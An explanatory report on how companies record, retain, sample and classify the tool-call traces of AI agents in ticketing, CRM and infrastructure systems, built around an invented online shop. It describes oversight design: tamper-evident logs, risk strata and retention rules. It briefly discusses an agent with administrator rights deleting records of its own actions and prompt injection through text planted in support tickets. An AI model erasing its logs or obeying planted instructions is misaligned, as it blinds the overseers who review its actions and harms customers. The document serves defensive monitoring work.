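# Sampling the tool-use records of AI agents that work in ticketing, CRM and infrastructure systems

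## Agents in business systems and the records they leave

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a search of support tickets or a command on a server. Companies now let agents answer customers, edit sales records and change settings on company computers, and the software around the agents records what they did. Nobody has time to read all these records, so reviewers read some and draw conclusions about the rest. Sampling here means choosing which records to read.

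There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defined one broadly as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of companies by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), used a narrower definition, counting only systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

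An agent's tools determine what it can do. A language model without tools can draft a refund email, but an agent with the right tools can also send the email and issue the refund. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 published tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to other programs. Action tools rose from an estimated 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein based these estimates on downloads and could not observe whether anyone called a tool after downloading it. Software development also accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the trend is better evidence about programmers' agents than about agents that issue refunds.

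### Ticketing, CRM and infrastructure

A ticketing system records each request for help from a customer or employee as a numbered ticket, which stays open until someone resolves it. AI agents sort tickets, pass them to the right team and look up answers. In some companies they also reply to the customer and close the ticket.

A customer relationship management (CRM) system stores a company's information about its customers, including contact details, orders, past conversations and sales in progress. Agents working in a CRM system fill in and correct records, draw up quotes, process orders and write to possible buyers.

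Infrastructure systems control the servers, databases, networks and user accounts that the company's other software depends on. Agents read alerts, restart failed services and change settings, sometimes from an administrator account that can alter almost anything.

Estimates of how many companies use agents for this work vary considerably depending on who runs the survey. Salesforce, which sells both CRM software and agents, surveyed 3,075 customer-service professionals in March and April 2026 and estimated that 66% of service organisations had agentic AI, up from 39% a year earlier. Salesforce's *State of Sales* (2026) gives a figure of 54% for sales teams, based on a survey of 4,050 sales professionals in August and September 2025. The most common uses were fulfilling orders, tracking how much of a product customers use, and creating quotes.

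In May and June 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues asked whether the company had moved beyond trials and begun to scale agents up within a given department. By this stricter measure, the shares fell to about 12% for IT and, in the breakdown in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 9% for service operations and 8% for marketing and sales. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling agents somewhere in the business, compared with 22% at smaller ones. Deccan Herald's *AI investment 2026* reports far higher deployment figures from a survey of 2,110 senior executives by the consultancy KPMG: 66% in technology and IT (chiefly to speed up coding), 55% in operations and 43% in marketing and sales.

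Official American figures are lower than most of these, even though they cover AI of every kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 52% of those used it in sales and marketing. So roughly 9% of all firms used AI in sales and marketing, and the share with sales agents could not have been higher. These figures count every firm equally, whatever its size. Weighting by employment raises the 18% to 32%. Agents are therefore probably common in the support and sales departments of large companies but still unusual across all firms.

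Infrastructure is the hardest of the three to measure, because none of these surveys separates agents that change live servers from agents that help programmers write code. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 infrastructure and operations leaders in late 2025 about where AI projects succeed or fail. About 53% reported successes in IT service management, which is largely ticketing. Failures were most frequent in auto-remediation (software that repairs faults without waiting for a person), self-healing infrastructure and agent-led workflows. These projects disappointed their owners, which doesn't mean that an agent broke a server, but the results do suggest that infrastructure agents are less dependable than ticketing agents.

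Companies that use agents also don't always trust them to complete tasks. In a survey of large US companies by PYMNTS, a payments news and research outlet, 89% used agentic AI, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks, with or without approval.

### A run and its trace

A tool call is one request by an agent to another program, together with its arguments (the details the agent supplies, such as an order number) and the result that comes back. A run is everything an agent does on one task, from the instruction to the last action. A trace is the stored record of a run, containing the messages, the tool calls and, where available, the model's reasoning.

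The research literature uses other terms. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing models that judge agents, uses "trajectory" for the ordered record of a whole task and "span" for a single step by the model or a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what programs do, also divides an agent's work into spans.

This short trace comes from Tarnbrook, an invented company that sells kitchen equipment online. One of its support agents has just dealt with a complaint about a kettle.

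| Step | Part of the trace | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Tarnbrook's software assigns ticket 48213 to the agent, with the refund policy: up to €50 for damaged goods, no approval needed |
| 2 | Tool call: read ticket | Argument: the ticket number. Result: a customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and asks for her money back |
| 3 | Tool call: look up customer | Argument: her email address. Result: one order, a kettle at €38, delivered six days ago; no earlier refunds |
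| 4 | Reasoning | The goods are damaged and the price is under the limit, so the policy allows a refund |
| 5 | Tool call: issue refund | Arguments: order number, €38, "damaged". Result: payment accepted, with a reference number |
| 6 | Tool call: send email | Arguments: her address and the text of the reply. Result: the mail server accepted the message |
| 7 | Tool call: update ticket | Arguments: a short note and the status "closed". Result: saved |
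| 8 | Closing message | The agent reports that it refunded €38 and told the customer |

In Stein's terms, steps 2 and 3 use perception tools and steps 5, 6 and 7 use action tools. Only the refund and the email have an external effect, meaning a consequence for someone or something outside the organisation that runs the agent. The ticket note stays inside Tarnbrook, where a colleague can correct it.

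The entries also have different sources. The model wrote the reasoning in step 4 and the report in step 8, but the payment program produced the reference number in step 5. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) makes a related distinction in its proposed method for labelling traces from retail customer service. Annotators label only the agent's observable behaviour, and consult the customer's messages and the tool results when needed to interpret it.

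A fault is anything in a run that a reviewer should report, whether a mistake, a breach of policy or a harmful act. The kettle run appears to have none. It would have one if the agent had refunded the wrong order, or had promised a replacement in the email and never arranged it. To notice the missing replacement, a reviewer would have to compare the text of step 6 with the whole list of calls, which is easy in a trace of eight steps. Real traces are often longer. *Canonical Procedural Actions* reports 973 separate occurrences of agent behaviour in the first 32 retail traces its annotators worked through, or about 30 per trace.

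That length affects how people supervise agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) collects several studies of this. In three user studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found plain action traces cumbersome for verifying an agent's work. In another study, seventeen developers said in interviews that oversight in practice meant spot-checking and rules of thumb, with little full review. Spot-checking is already a kind of sampling, but nobody can say how a given trace was picked or what the unread ones might contain.

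### One week at Tarnbrook

In one week, Tarnbrook's agents make 60,000 runs, and its reviewers can read the traces of 600, or 1%. The traces they choose are the review sample. To choose them well, the company first sorts the runs into strata, which are groups of runs with the same level of risk, and samples each stratum at a single rate.

| Stratum | What the runs do | Runs in the week | Share of all runs |
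|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only read or write internal ticket notes | 50,000 | 83.3% |
| B | Make reversible edits to CRM records | 9,000 | 15.0% |
| C | Send customers messages or money | 900 | 1.5% |
| D | Change infrastructure with administrator rights | 100 | 0.2% |

Each run counts once, in the most serious stratum that any of its actions reaches. So the kettle run belongs in C, although only two of its eight steps affected anyone outside the company.

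The proportions are invented, but it is realistic for serious runs to be much rarer than harmless ones. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API (the interface through which customers' own programs use its models) were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That figure is only roughly comparable with Tarnbrook's, which counts runs rather than calls. Some companies will have far more in stratum C. Salesforce, for example, reports that its own sales agents contacted 130,000 potential customers in four months, or about 7,500 a week.

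A purely random 1% sample of Tarnbrook's runs would include, on average, one run from D. Whether that makes it a bad sample depends on what the reviewers want to use it for.

### Three purposes of review

Reviewers who want to find harm in time to act on it have to read records soon after the agent acts, starting where the damage would be worst. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. A reviewer reading weekly batches would have reached that trace days too late. For this purpose, Tarnbrook's reviewers should read the D runs and the odd-looking C runs within hours, or sooner, and skip nearly all of the ticket notes. The resulting sample is deliberately unrepresentative, because reviewers select runs that are dangerous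 or look wrong.

Estimating how often faults occur instead requires selecting runs at random. Every run must have some chance of being selected, and reviewers must know that chance (the run's inclusion probability). They also cannot swap a dull run for a more interesting one. The 0.8% above is an estimate of this kind, from 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic drew at random. Random selection protects against a lopsided sample, but Claude judged which calls were irreversible, so any errors in its judgement carry over into the figure.

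Anthropic's sample also shows why the choice between sampling single calls and whole runs matters. Anthropic could not reliably join separate requests from its customers' agents into whole sessions, so it sampled single calls. A run of forty calls therefore supplies ten times as many candidates as a run of four. As Anthropic notes, this overrepresents agents that work in many small steps, such as those that edit code, relative to their number of tasks. A company that operates its own agents can usually do better by sampling whole runs, as Tarnbrook does. A reviewer who saw only step 5 of the kettle trace would know that €38 went out but not whether the customer had asked for it.

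Developers who want to improve an agent need examples of failures, preferably different ones, because they learn very little from a twentieth trace in which the agent misreads the same refund rule. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system built to find such examples. A language model reads complete conversation records and looks for signs of an unhappy user. Some signs are explicit, such as a thumbs-down, a failed tool call or an abandoned session. The model has to infer others from the wording, as when a user keeps repeating a question. A second stage then looks for the cause in the suspicious sessions. The resulting collection cannot be used to estimate how often the agent fails, because the search selects for complaints. The search is also a weak way to find harm, because users are unlikely to complain about some harmful errors, such as being paid the same refund twice.

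Tarnbrook has one budget of 600 runs for all these purposes. They can share some of the reading, provided that the reviewers record how each trace entered the sample. If a random draw from stratum A turns up a garbled ticket note, the developers can use that trace too. But a trace that a reviewer opened on suspicion cannot go into the estimate as if it were a random draw.

Srikumar and Nguyen complain that companies now decide what to monitor based more on engineering budgets than on risk. They recommend watching high-stakes deployments heavily instead of spreading attention evenly, which is sound advice for catching harm. But if Tarnbrook took it to the extreme and used all 600 readings on the 1,000 runs in strata C and D, it would learn nothing about the other 59,000 runs, including whether the agents in stratum A actually confine themselves to ticket notes.

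## What is recorded and kept before anyone reviews it

Tarnbrook's reviewers pick their 600 traces from those the company recorded and still has. By then, engineers have already decided what a trace contains and which traces to keep. People call several of these decisions "sampling," although they happen at different times and often involve different people.

| Decision | When someone makes it | Example at Tarnbrook |
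|---|---|---|
| Recording | Before the agent starts work | Whether the trace of a refund includes the amount and the order number |
| Retention | When a run starts or ends | Whether to store the trace of a particular run, and for how long |
| Automatic screening | After storage | Which stored traces software checks for warning signs |
| Reading | Last | Which 600 traces the reviewers examine |

Information lost at any of these stages is also missing from the later ones. If Tarnbrook never recorded the arguments of its refund calls, a reviewer can see that the agent issued a refund but not how much it paid or for which order, and rereading the record won't recover those details.

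The losses also multiply. Suppose Tarnbrook keeps 10% of its traces at random, half of the faulty traces it keeps reach a reviewer, and reviewers recognise the fault in 80% of those. They will report 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 4%, of the faulty runs. Even perfect reviewers who read every stored trace would find only 10%. Records from other systems can sometimes fill part of the gap. The payment program lists refunds, for instance, but not the customer's complaint or the policy the agent was following.

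### How tracing works

For each span, or single step, tracing software records a start time, an end time, a status and some context, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (2026). Spans from the same run share an identifier, and each span also points to its parent, the operation that led to it. The top span represents the whole run. The kettle run from the previous section would look roughly like this:

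```
Run: support agent, ticket 48213
├── model call
├── tool call: read ticket
├── model call
├── tool call: look up customer
├── model call
├── tool call: issue refund
│   └── payment program processes the refund
├── model call
├── tool call: send email
├── model call
├── tool call: update ticket
└── model call (writes the closing message)
```

The payment program's span appears in this tree only if the program receives the run's identifier along with the refund request. Many tools used to lack this link. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that an agent and a tool server connected through the Model Context Protocol would produce two unlinked traces. The version of the protocol dated 28 July 2026 standardizes the names of the fields that carry the identifier, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body for open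 agent standards.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of these spans and their fields, so one monitoring product can read traces from many kinds of agent. The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository still listed them as "Development" and had no official release.

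Field names can change between versions. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field that identifies the model's provider. Existing software keeps using the older names unless someone switches it over, so two agents in one company may record the same fact under different names. A reviewer who searches for only one name will miss the traces that use the other, and the search won't produce an error.

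Support for the standard is growing nonetheless. According to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026), Anthropic added trace export in this format to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. For CRM agents, Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an interface that exports every step of an agent session, including messages, model calls and actions.

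Agents built on other frameworks may need more work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that connecting each new framework takes "substantial engineering time", and describes a trial in which agents did much of this work while engineers reviewed their plans and code.

### The fields a reviewer needs

To judge a tool call, a reviewer needs to know who made it, for whom and with what authority, and what happened. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its companion document on agent spans cover only some of this information.

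| Field | Why a reviewer needs it | Place in the OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | To find other runs by the same agent and version | Agent's name, identifier and version, where available |
| Person the agent acts for | To check that this person could legitimately ask for the action | No field in the list for tool calls |
| Permissions in force | To see what the agent could have done at that moment | No field in the list for tool calls |
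| Full arguments | To see exactly what the agent requested | Optional, off by default |
| Result | To see what the other program returned | Optional, off by default; an error type if the call failed |
| Approval | To see who agreed to the action, if anyone did | No field in the list for tool calls |
| Time | To put events in order and compare them with other systems' records | Start and end of every span |

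A company that turns on tracing and changes no other settings may therefore learn little more than that the refund tool ran for half a second without an error. Defaults also differ between products. Of the two agent frameworks that Cloudflare's *Tracing* covers, Think stores messages and tool contents only if a developer asks for them, while Flue stores both unless a developer turns this off. Cloudflare's traces also show approvals as separate spans.

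Companies can add the missing fields themselves. AAIF recommends recording the user or workspace, the approval status, and a flag for calls with side effects. It also recommends recording the versions of the tool and of the agent's instructions, which lets a reviewer check whether a fault began with a particular update.

An agent's permissions can change between a tool call and its review. If an administrator removes the agent's access to the customer database on Tuesday, a reviewer who looks up the account on Friday will not see that it had access on Monday. The tracing software should copy the permissions into the record at the time of the call, or at least record which version of the permission settings applied.

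### Deciding at the start of a run or at the end

In head-based retention, which vendors usually call head-based sampling, the tracing software decides at the start of a run whether to keep it. Sentry's monitoring product works this way, and its documentation, *Sampling Strategies*, explains that every later span inherits the first decision, so the software keeps either the whole run or none of it.

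Suppose Tarnbrook keeps the traces of 10% of its runs this way, and an agent starts work on a complaint about a dented saucepan. Before the agent reads the ticket, the software draws a random number to decide whether to keep the trace. The agent refunds €31 and emails the customer, but the ticketing system times out on the last tool call. The ticket stays open, so another agent may pick it up and pay the customer again. The failure doesn't make the trace more likely to be kept, because the software drew the number before the failure happened. If five runs fail like this in a week, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that Tarnbrook keeps none of their traces.

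Head-based retention can use different rates for different traffic. OpenTelemetry lists fields that software should supply when a span begins, because retention rules may depend on them: the type of operation, the model and its provider, and the server's address and port. These fields don't distinguish a refund from a ticket note. A company can also set a rate for each agent. Sentry recommends keeping every agent run, and its example code keeps only 20% of other traffic. Tarnbrook could easily keep every run by an agent with an administrator account, which would cover stratum D. Stratum C is harder to cover, because the same support agent may write a note in one run and send money in the next.

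In tail-based retention, a collecting program holds all of a run's spans until the run ends, then applies a rule such as "keep every run with a failed call or a refund, and 10% of the others". This rule would keep the saucepan run, which had both a failed call and a refund.

To decide whether to keep a trace after the run ends, the collector needs enough temporary storage for every unfinished run, and all the spans of a run have to reach the same place. Someone also has to set how long the collector waits. If an agent pauses overnight for a manager's approval, or crashes without closing its top span, the collector may apply its rule to an incomplete trace.

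A tail-based rule can also catch only the problems it is written to detect. AAIF points out that an agent can call the wrong tool or work from outdated data and still finish with a clean status and no errors. A refund for the wrong order, for example, would look like a success. A rule that keeps only failed runs would therefore discard the records of many of the faults that matter most, so the rule should name types of action as well as types of error.

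One advantage of random head-based retention is that it doesn't distort estimates of how often faults occur. If Tarnbrook keeps about 6,000 of the week's 60,000 runs at random and its reviewers draw 600 of those at random, every run has had a 1% chance of review, just as if the reviewers had drawn from all 60,000. Tail-based retention keeps some kinds of run at higher rates than others, so Tarnbrook would have to correct its estimate for those differences.

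### Storage cost and personal data

There is a strong case for keeping every call that sends money, contacts a customer or changes a server. When a customer disputes a refund three weeks later, Tarnbrook needs the trace of that refund, which a random sample of refunds may not include. Such runs are also rare, so their traces take up little storage. If an average trace is 200 kilobytes, Tarnbrook's 60,000 weekly runs produce 12 gigabytes, and the 1,000 runs in strata C and D account for 0.2 gigabytes of that.

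Sentry goes further, arguing that it makes little sense to drop any agent traces to save money, because the model calls behind them cost orders of magnitude more than the traces. Sentry sells trace storage, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the comparison is reasonable for a company of Tarnbrook's size.

Larger companies with longer runs face a harder problem. AAIF notes that a single run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), or roughly a megabyte of text or more. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories would find it impractically expensive to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and that other companies would hold much of the data anyway. They suggest that companies log selectively, as engineers do in network security, where they record perhaps one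 in every thousand packets of traffic.

Packet sampling is a better precedent for ticket notes than for refunds. Each packet is a small part of a longer exchange, so the packets that engineers record still show roughly who was communicating with whom. But a refund is a complete event, and if the sample omits it, no other record in the sample can replace it.

Privacy is a more serious objection to keeping everything, especially for CRM agents. Even the short kettle trace contains a customer's email address, her purchase and her complaint. A store of such traces amounts to a second copy of the CRM system, sometimes with weaker protection. Greptime warns that anyone with access to the traces can read content recorded directly on the spans. If a customer asks Tarnbrook to delete her data, the company has to find it in the traces too. OpenTelemetry leaves content off by default partly for these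 reasons.

Companies can remove sensitive details before storing a trace, and AAIF advises doing this as early as possible, before the data leaves the company's systems. But heavy redaction can make a trace useless for review. AAIF's sample record replaces all the arguments of a search with a redaction mark and summarises the result as "10 issues returned, 3 open". A reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had searched for the right thing. A better method for Tarnbrook would be to replace each customer's email address with a unique code, used wherever the address appears. The reviewer could then confirm that the complaint, the refund and the reply all concerned one customer without learning who she was.

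Another compromise is to keep metadata (tool names, times, statuses and approvals) for every run, and full content for only some. AAIF would store raw content only for sampled runs, failures and deliberate debugging. Reviewers could still use the metadata to count refunds or spot a call that an agent repeated forty times. They would miss a fault that appears only in the text, such as a false promise in an email, if the run looked normal and fell outside the sample.

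For large or sensitive systems, OpenTelemetry recommends that the company store the content separately and put only a reference to it on the span. The content can then have its own access rules and deletion date. OpenTelemetry also advises that software supporting this should hand over the content whether or not it keeps the span. A company could therefore use head-based retention for performance monitoring and still have the full text of the runs it dropped, if it stores enough identifiers with the text to reassemble each run.

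Tarnbrook combines these ideas. It keeps the full content of every run for 30 days, about 51 gigabytes in all, in a store that only the reviewers and their screening software can open. It then deletes the content of A and B runs, except those in which a reviewer found a fault, and keeps their metadata. It keeps C and D runs in full for six months. During the first 30 days, the company holds more personal data than it will probably need, but the evidence is still available if someone discovers a fault in the second week.

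### Records that the agent cannot alter

An agent with administrator rights may be able to delete the records of its own actions. An agent told to free up disk space might reasonably delete a folder of large, old log files without intending to hide anything. An attacker who takes control of an agent through text planted in a support ticket would have a stronger motive to delete records. In both cases, the lost records would be in stratum D, where reviewers need them most.

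Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete existing ones before a set date. It protects the records only if it belongs to an account that the agent cannot control. The agent also shouldn't write the entries itself, because it could add false ones. A safer design sends every tool call through a separate program, which records the request, passes it on and records the result.

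A hash chain makes later changes to the records detectable. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data and that changes if the data changes. For each new record *r*ₙ, the storage program computes *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ), where *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash. If someone edits record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone who controls the whole store could recompute the chain or cut off its end, so Tarnbrook should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. The chain can't reveal a call that nobody recorded.

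Storing message content separately largely avoids a conflict between permanent records and a customer's right to have her data deleted. The chain contains only a hash of each message, computed with a random value so that nobody can guess the message from the hash. Tarnbrook can later delete the message and the random value without breaking the chain.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, a class defined mainly by a system's purpose, to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from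 their faces or other physical traits. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't specify fields such as tool-call arguments or approvals.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers and also requires them to monitor how the system operates, but neither article requires anyone to read every log.

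These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as machinery and medical devices. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

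Many support and CRM agents will probably fall outside the high-risk class even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include answering product complaints or correcting delivery addresses. But a small change of purpose can move an agent into that class. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, so a sales agent that decides which customers may pay in instalments could qualify. So could a ticketing agent that assigns work to employees according to their behaviour or personal traits, or an infrastructure agent that serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

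These articles set no minimum period for keeping the logs of agents outside the class. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation still applies to the personal data in those agents' traces, and it lets companies keep that data only as long as its purpose requires. Tarnbrook therefore has to justify keeping refund traces for six months, for example by showing how long customers usually take to dispute a payment.

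## Which actions count as privileged, external or hard to reverse

Tarnbrook keeps the full traces of C and D runs for six months but deletes most other content after 30 days, so a run sorted into the wrong stratum may lose its evidence too early. So far the sorting has relied on short descriptions such as "send customers messages or money". Traces don't include such descriptions, so for each call reviewers have to work out what the agent's account could do, whom the call affected and whether anyone can undo it.

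### Permission, external effect and reversibility

An action is privileged if the agent performs it from an account with unusually wide permissions, such as an administrator's. Permissions are what the account is technically able to read or change, and instructions to the agent don't alter them. An agent that Tarnbrook has told never to delete orders still has permission to delete them if its account can.

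An external effect reaches someone or something outside the company, such as a customer who receives an email or a supplier whose ordering system accepts a purchase.

Reversibility describes whether someone can undo an action, how quickly, and with how much effort or expense. Undoing an action means restoring the earlier state, not just making amends. Tarnbrook can send a second email to correct the first, but the customer has still read the first. Someone also has to be available to undo the action. As the software vendor TinyFish argues in a newsletter, an undo that exists "somewhere in principle" doesn't make an action reversible.

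The three properties vary independently. In this table, each of the last three actions differs from the first in only one property.

| Action at Tarnbrook | Permission | External effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent adds a private ticket note from a support account | Narrow | None | Delete the note |
| An agent adds the same note from an administrator account | Wide | None | Delete the note |
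| An agent using a support account hides a customer's product review on the shop's website | Narrow | Shoppers cannot see the review | Show the review again |
| An agent merges two tickets from a support account, in a system that cannot separate them | Narrow | None | Copy every message back by hand |

A company that reviewed only administrator accounts would therefore miss the merged tickets and the hidden review. Some actions can also be undone only for a limited time. If an agent moves a customer's delivery from Tuesday to Wednesday, the change is easy to undo on Monday afternoon, but by Tuesday evening the original delivery time has passed.

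### The number of records and text from outsiders

Two more properties affect how serious an action is. The first is how many records it involves. Suppose a Tarnbrook agent overwrites one customer's phone number with a wrong one. A colleague can look up the right number and correct it in a minute. If the agent makes the same mistake in a bulk import of 12,000 customers, and Tarnbrook has no earlier copy to restore, correcting the numbers at the same rate will take 200 hours. Both runs fit the description "a reversible edit to CRM records", and both might contain a single tool call.

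The number of records an action will affect is easy to misjudge, because people often give agents loosely worded tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic permission check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 128 prompts of this kind. The user's intention is clear in each, but the prompt leaves open which items the agent should act on, how far the damage could spread or how risky the action is. A request to "tidy up the duplicate customers" at Tarnbrook would have the same weakness. The arguments of the resulting call may not show the number of records either. If the agent asks the CRM system to update every customer in Spain, only the result will show whether that meant 40 people or 4,000.

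The other property is whether the agent has read text from outsiders before it acts. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a support ticket or a web page, hoping that the agent will follow them as if they came from its own company. Anthropic, in its discussion of trustworthy agents, warns that prompt injection can trick models into harmful actions they would not otherwise take. Stein points out that such an attack works only if the agent encounters the planted text and has tools to act on it.

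At Tarnbrook, almost every support run starts with a customer's message, so outside text doesn't help reviewers choose between support runs. Outside text is more informative in the runs of an infrastructure agent, which normally reads only alerts from the company's own servers. If an alert quotes an error message that includes something a stranger typed into a web form, the agent has read outside text just before using an administrator account. Reviewers can find this out only from the earlier steps of the run, because the call may look the same either way.

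### Four hard cases

Many ticketing systems use the same form for private notes and public replies. An agent at Tarnbrook writes both with a tool named "add comment", and one argument determines whether the customer receives the text. If the argument is "private", the comment stays inside the company and a colleague can delete it, so the run belongs in stratum A. If it is "public", the system emails the customer within seconds, so the run belongs in stratum C. Reviewers can't tell the two runs apart if the tracing software doesn't record arguments.

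**A CRM edit that starts a campaign.** An agent changes a customer's status from "active" to "lapsed". Tarnbrook's marketing team has set a rule that emails lapsed customers a discount code fifteen minutes later. The agent's trace shows a successful edit to one field but no email, because the CRM system sends the email after the run has ended. Changing the status back within fifteen minutes may stop the message, but after that the customer has the code. This run belongs in C, although every call in it looks like a B call. Classifying it correctly requires knowing which fields trigger automatic rules, and the marketing team may add new rules at any time.

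An agent that looks up a database password can then do whatever the password allows, so its permissions grow in the middle of the run, even though the lookup is a read and changes nothing in the password store. The password also enters the trace, where anyone with access to the trace store can read it. If Tarnbrook rents its model from an outside provider, the password leaves the company when the agent's software passes the result to the model. Tarnbrook can undo the damage by changing the password, but only if somebody notices. At Tarnbrook only infrastructure agents should open the password store, and they do so to change a server, so their runs are in D anyway. A support agent's run would also belong in D if the agent opened the store, whatever it did next.

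An agent that uses an administrator account only for reading could change almost anything but changes nothing. Classifying the run by permission alone would put it in D. If Tarnbrook ran a health check of this kind every five minutes, it would add 2,016 runs a week to a stratum that now contains 100. Classifying the run by effect alone would hide the risk that one bad command could take down the shop. It would be better for Tarnbrook to give the health check a read-only account. Until it does, reviewers should record the wide permission separately and not treat each check as a change to a server.

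### Whether a tool's name is enough

The four cases already suggest that a tool's name is a poor basis for classification. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, offer a more useful one. They define a boundary action as a message or tool call that an agent has fully specified but not yet sent or carried out, and that could have at least one of three effects:

- it changes another system or sends information to another party;
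- it creates, edits or deletes something that remains after the run;
- it delivers a result to a user or to another system.

They state that whether an action counts depends on its potential effect, not on a fixed list of tool names. The call has to be fully specified, so its arguments count too. A public comment therefore has the first effect, while a private one has only the second.

In the kettle run from the first section, the refund, email, ticket update and closing message are boundary actions, but the two look-ups are not. The closing message counts because it delivers a result. The definition is broad enough to include even a ticket note, which remains after the run, so most of Tarnbrook's 60,000 runs contain at least one boundary action. It identifies the steps worth classifying, but a company still needs permission, external effect and reversibility to rank them. The first effect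 in the definition is also broader than an external effect as used here, since the other system could belong to the same company.

The definition also leaves out read-only operations, including the look-up in the password store. That is reasonable for Liu and colleagues, who want to stop a harmful action just before it happens. If an agent later uses a stolen password to change something, that change is itself a boundary action, and a check can stop it. But by the time someone reviews a stored trace, a password or medical record may already be somewhere it shouldn't be. For reviewers, reads of secrets and sensitive personal data should therefore count as actions with effects.

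Some calls are hard to classify even with the arguments. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says its automatic reviewer cannot judge a command such as `python script.py` from the text alone, so it opens the file to see what the script contains before deciding. Stein describes a similar difficulty with browser tools, which can download a necessary file or malware, unlike a cryptocurrency transfer tool, which has one clear purpose. TinyFish notes that GitLab, a software development platform, sorts tool calls by whether they read, write or delete. This is better than sorting by tool name, but it would group the ticket note with the public reply as writes, and the password look-up with the harmless reads.

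The information a reviewer needs is spread over several places:

| Property | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Permission | The account's settings at the time of the call |
| External effect | The arguments, and any automatic rules in the system that receives the call |
| Reversibility | The receiving system's backups, recycle bins and deadlines |
| Number of records | The arguments or the result |
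| Text from outsiders | The earlier steps of the run |

A tool's name is still a useful starting point. Tarnbrook could list its tools and give each one the class of the worst effect it can have with the agent's current account and settings. Software would then move a call to a milder class only if the recorded arguments justify it. "Add comment" would start in class C and move to class A when the argument is "private". A run with missing arguments would stay in class C. This would put some harmless runs in the wrong stratum, but it would keep harmful ones from being grouped with the ticket notes. Someone would have to update the list whenever a tool, an account or an automatic rule changes.

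### Anthropic's study of tool calls

The first section's estimate of irreversible calls comes from the largest published attempt to classify agents' actions by their effects. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude classified each one using the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. Claude judged whether the action was reversible, whether a human was involved and whether the agent had any safeguards, such as restricted permissions. It also scored risk and independence from human direction on scales from 1 to 10.

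By these labels, 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. All three figures are uncertain because Anthropic could see only what its customers' programs sent to the model. It couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether an employee checked the agent's work afterwards. It suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests. Privacy rules also prevented its researchers from reading the underlying data, although they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could.

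Sampling error adds an uncertainty of only about 0.02 percentage points either way to the 0.8% figure, because the sample is so large. Labelling errors could matter far more. If Claude found every irreversible call but also labelled one in 250 reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the roughly 8,000 calls behind the 0.8% would be mistakes, and the true share would be 0.4%. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls and made no other errors, the true share would be 1.6%. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show why a rare class of action is hard to measure with an imperfect classifier, even in a large sample.

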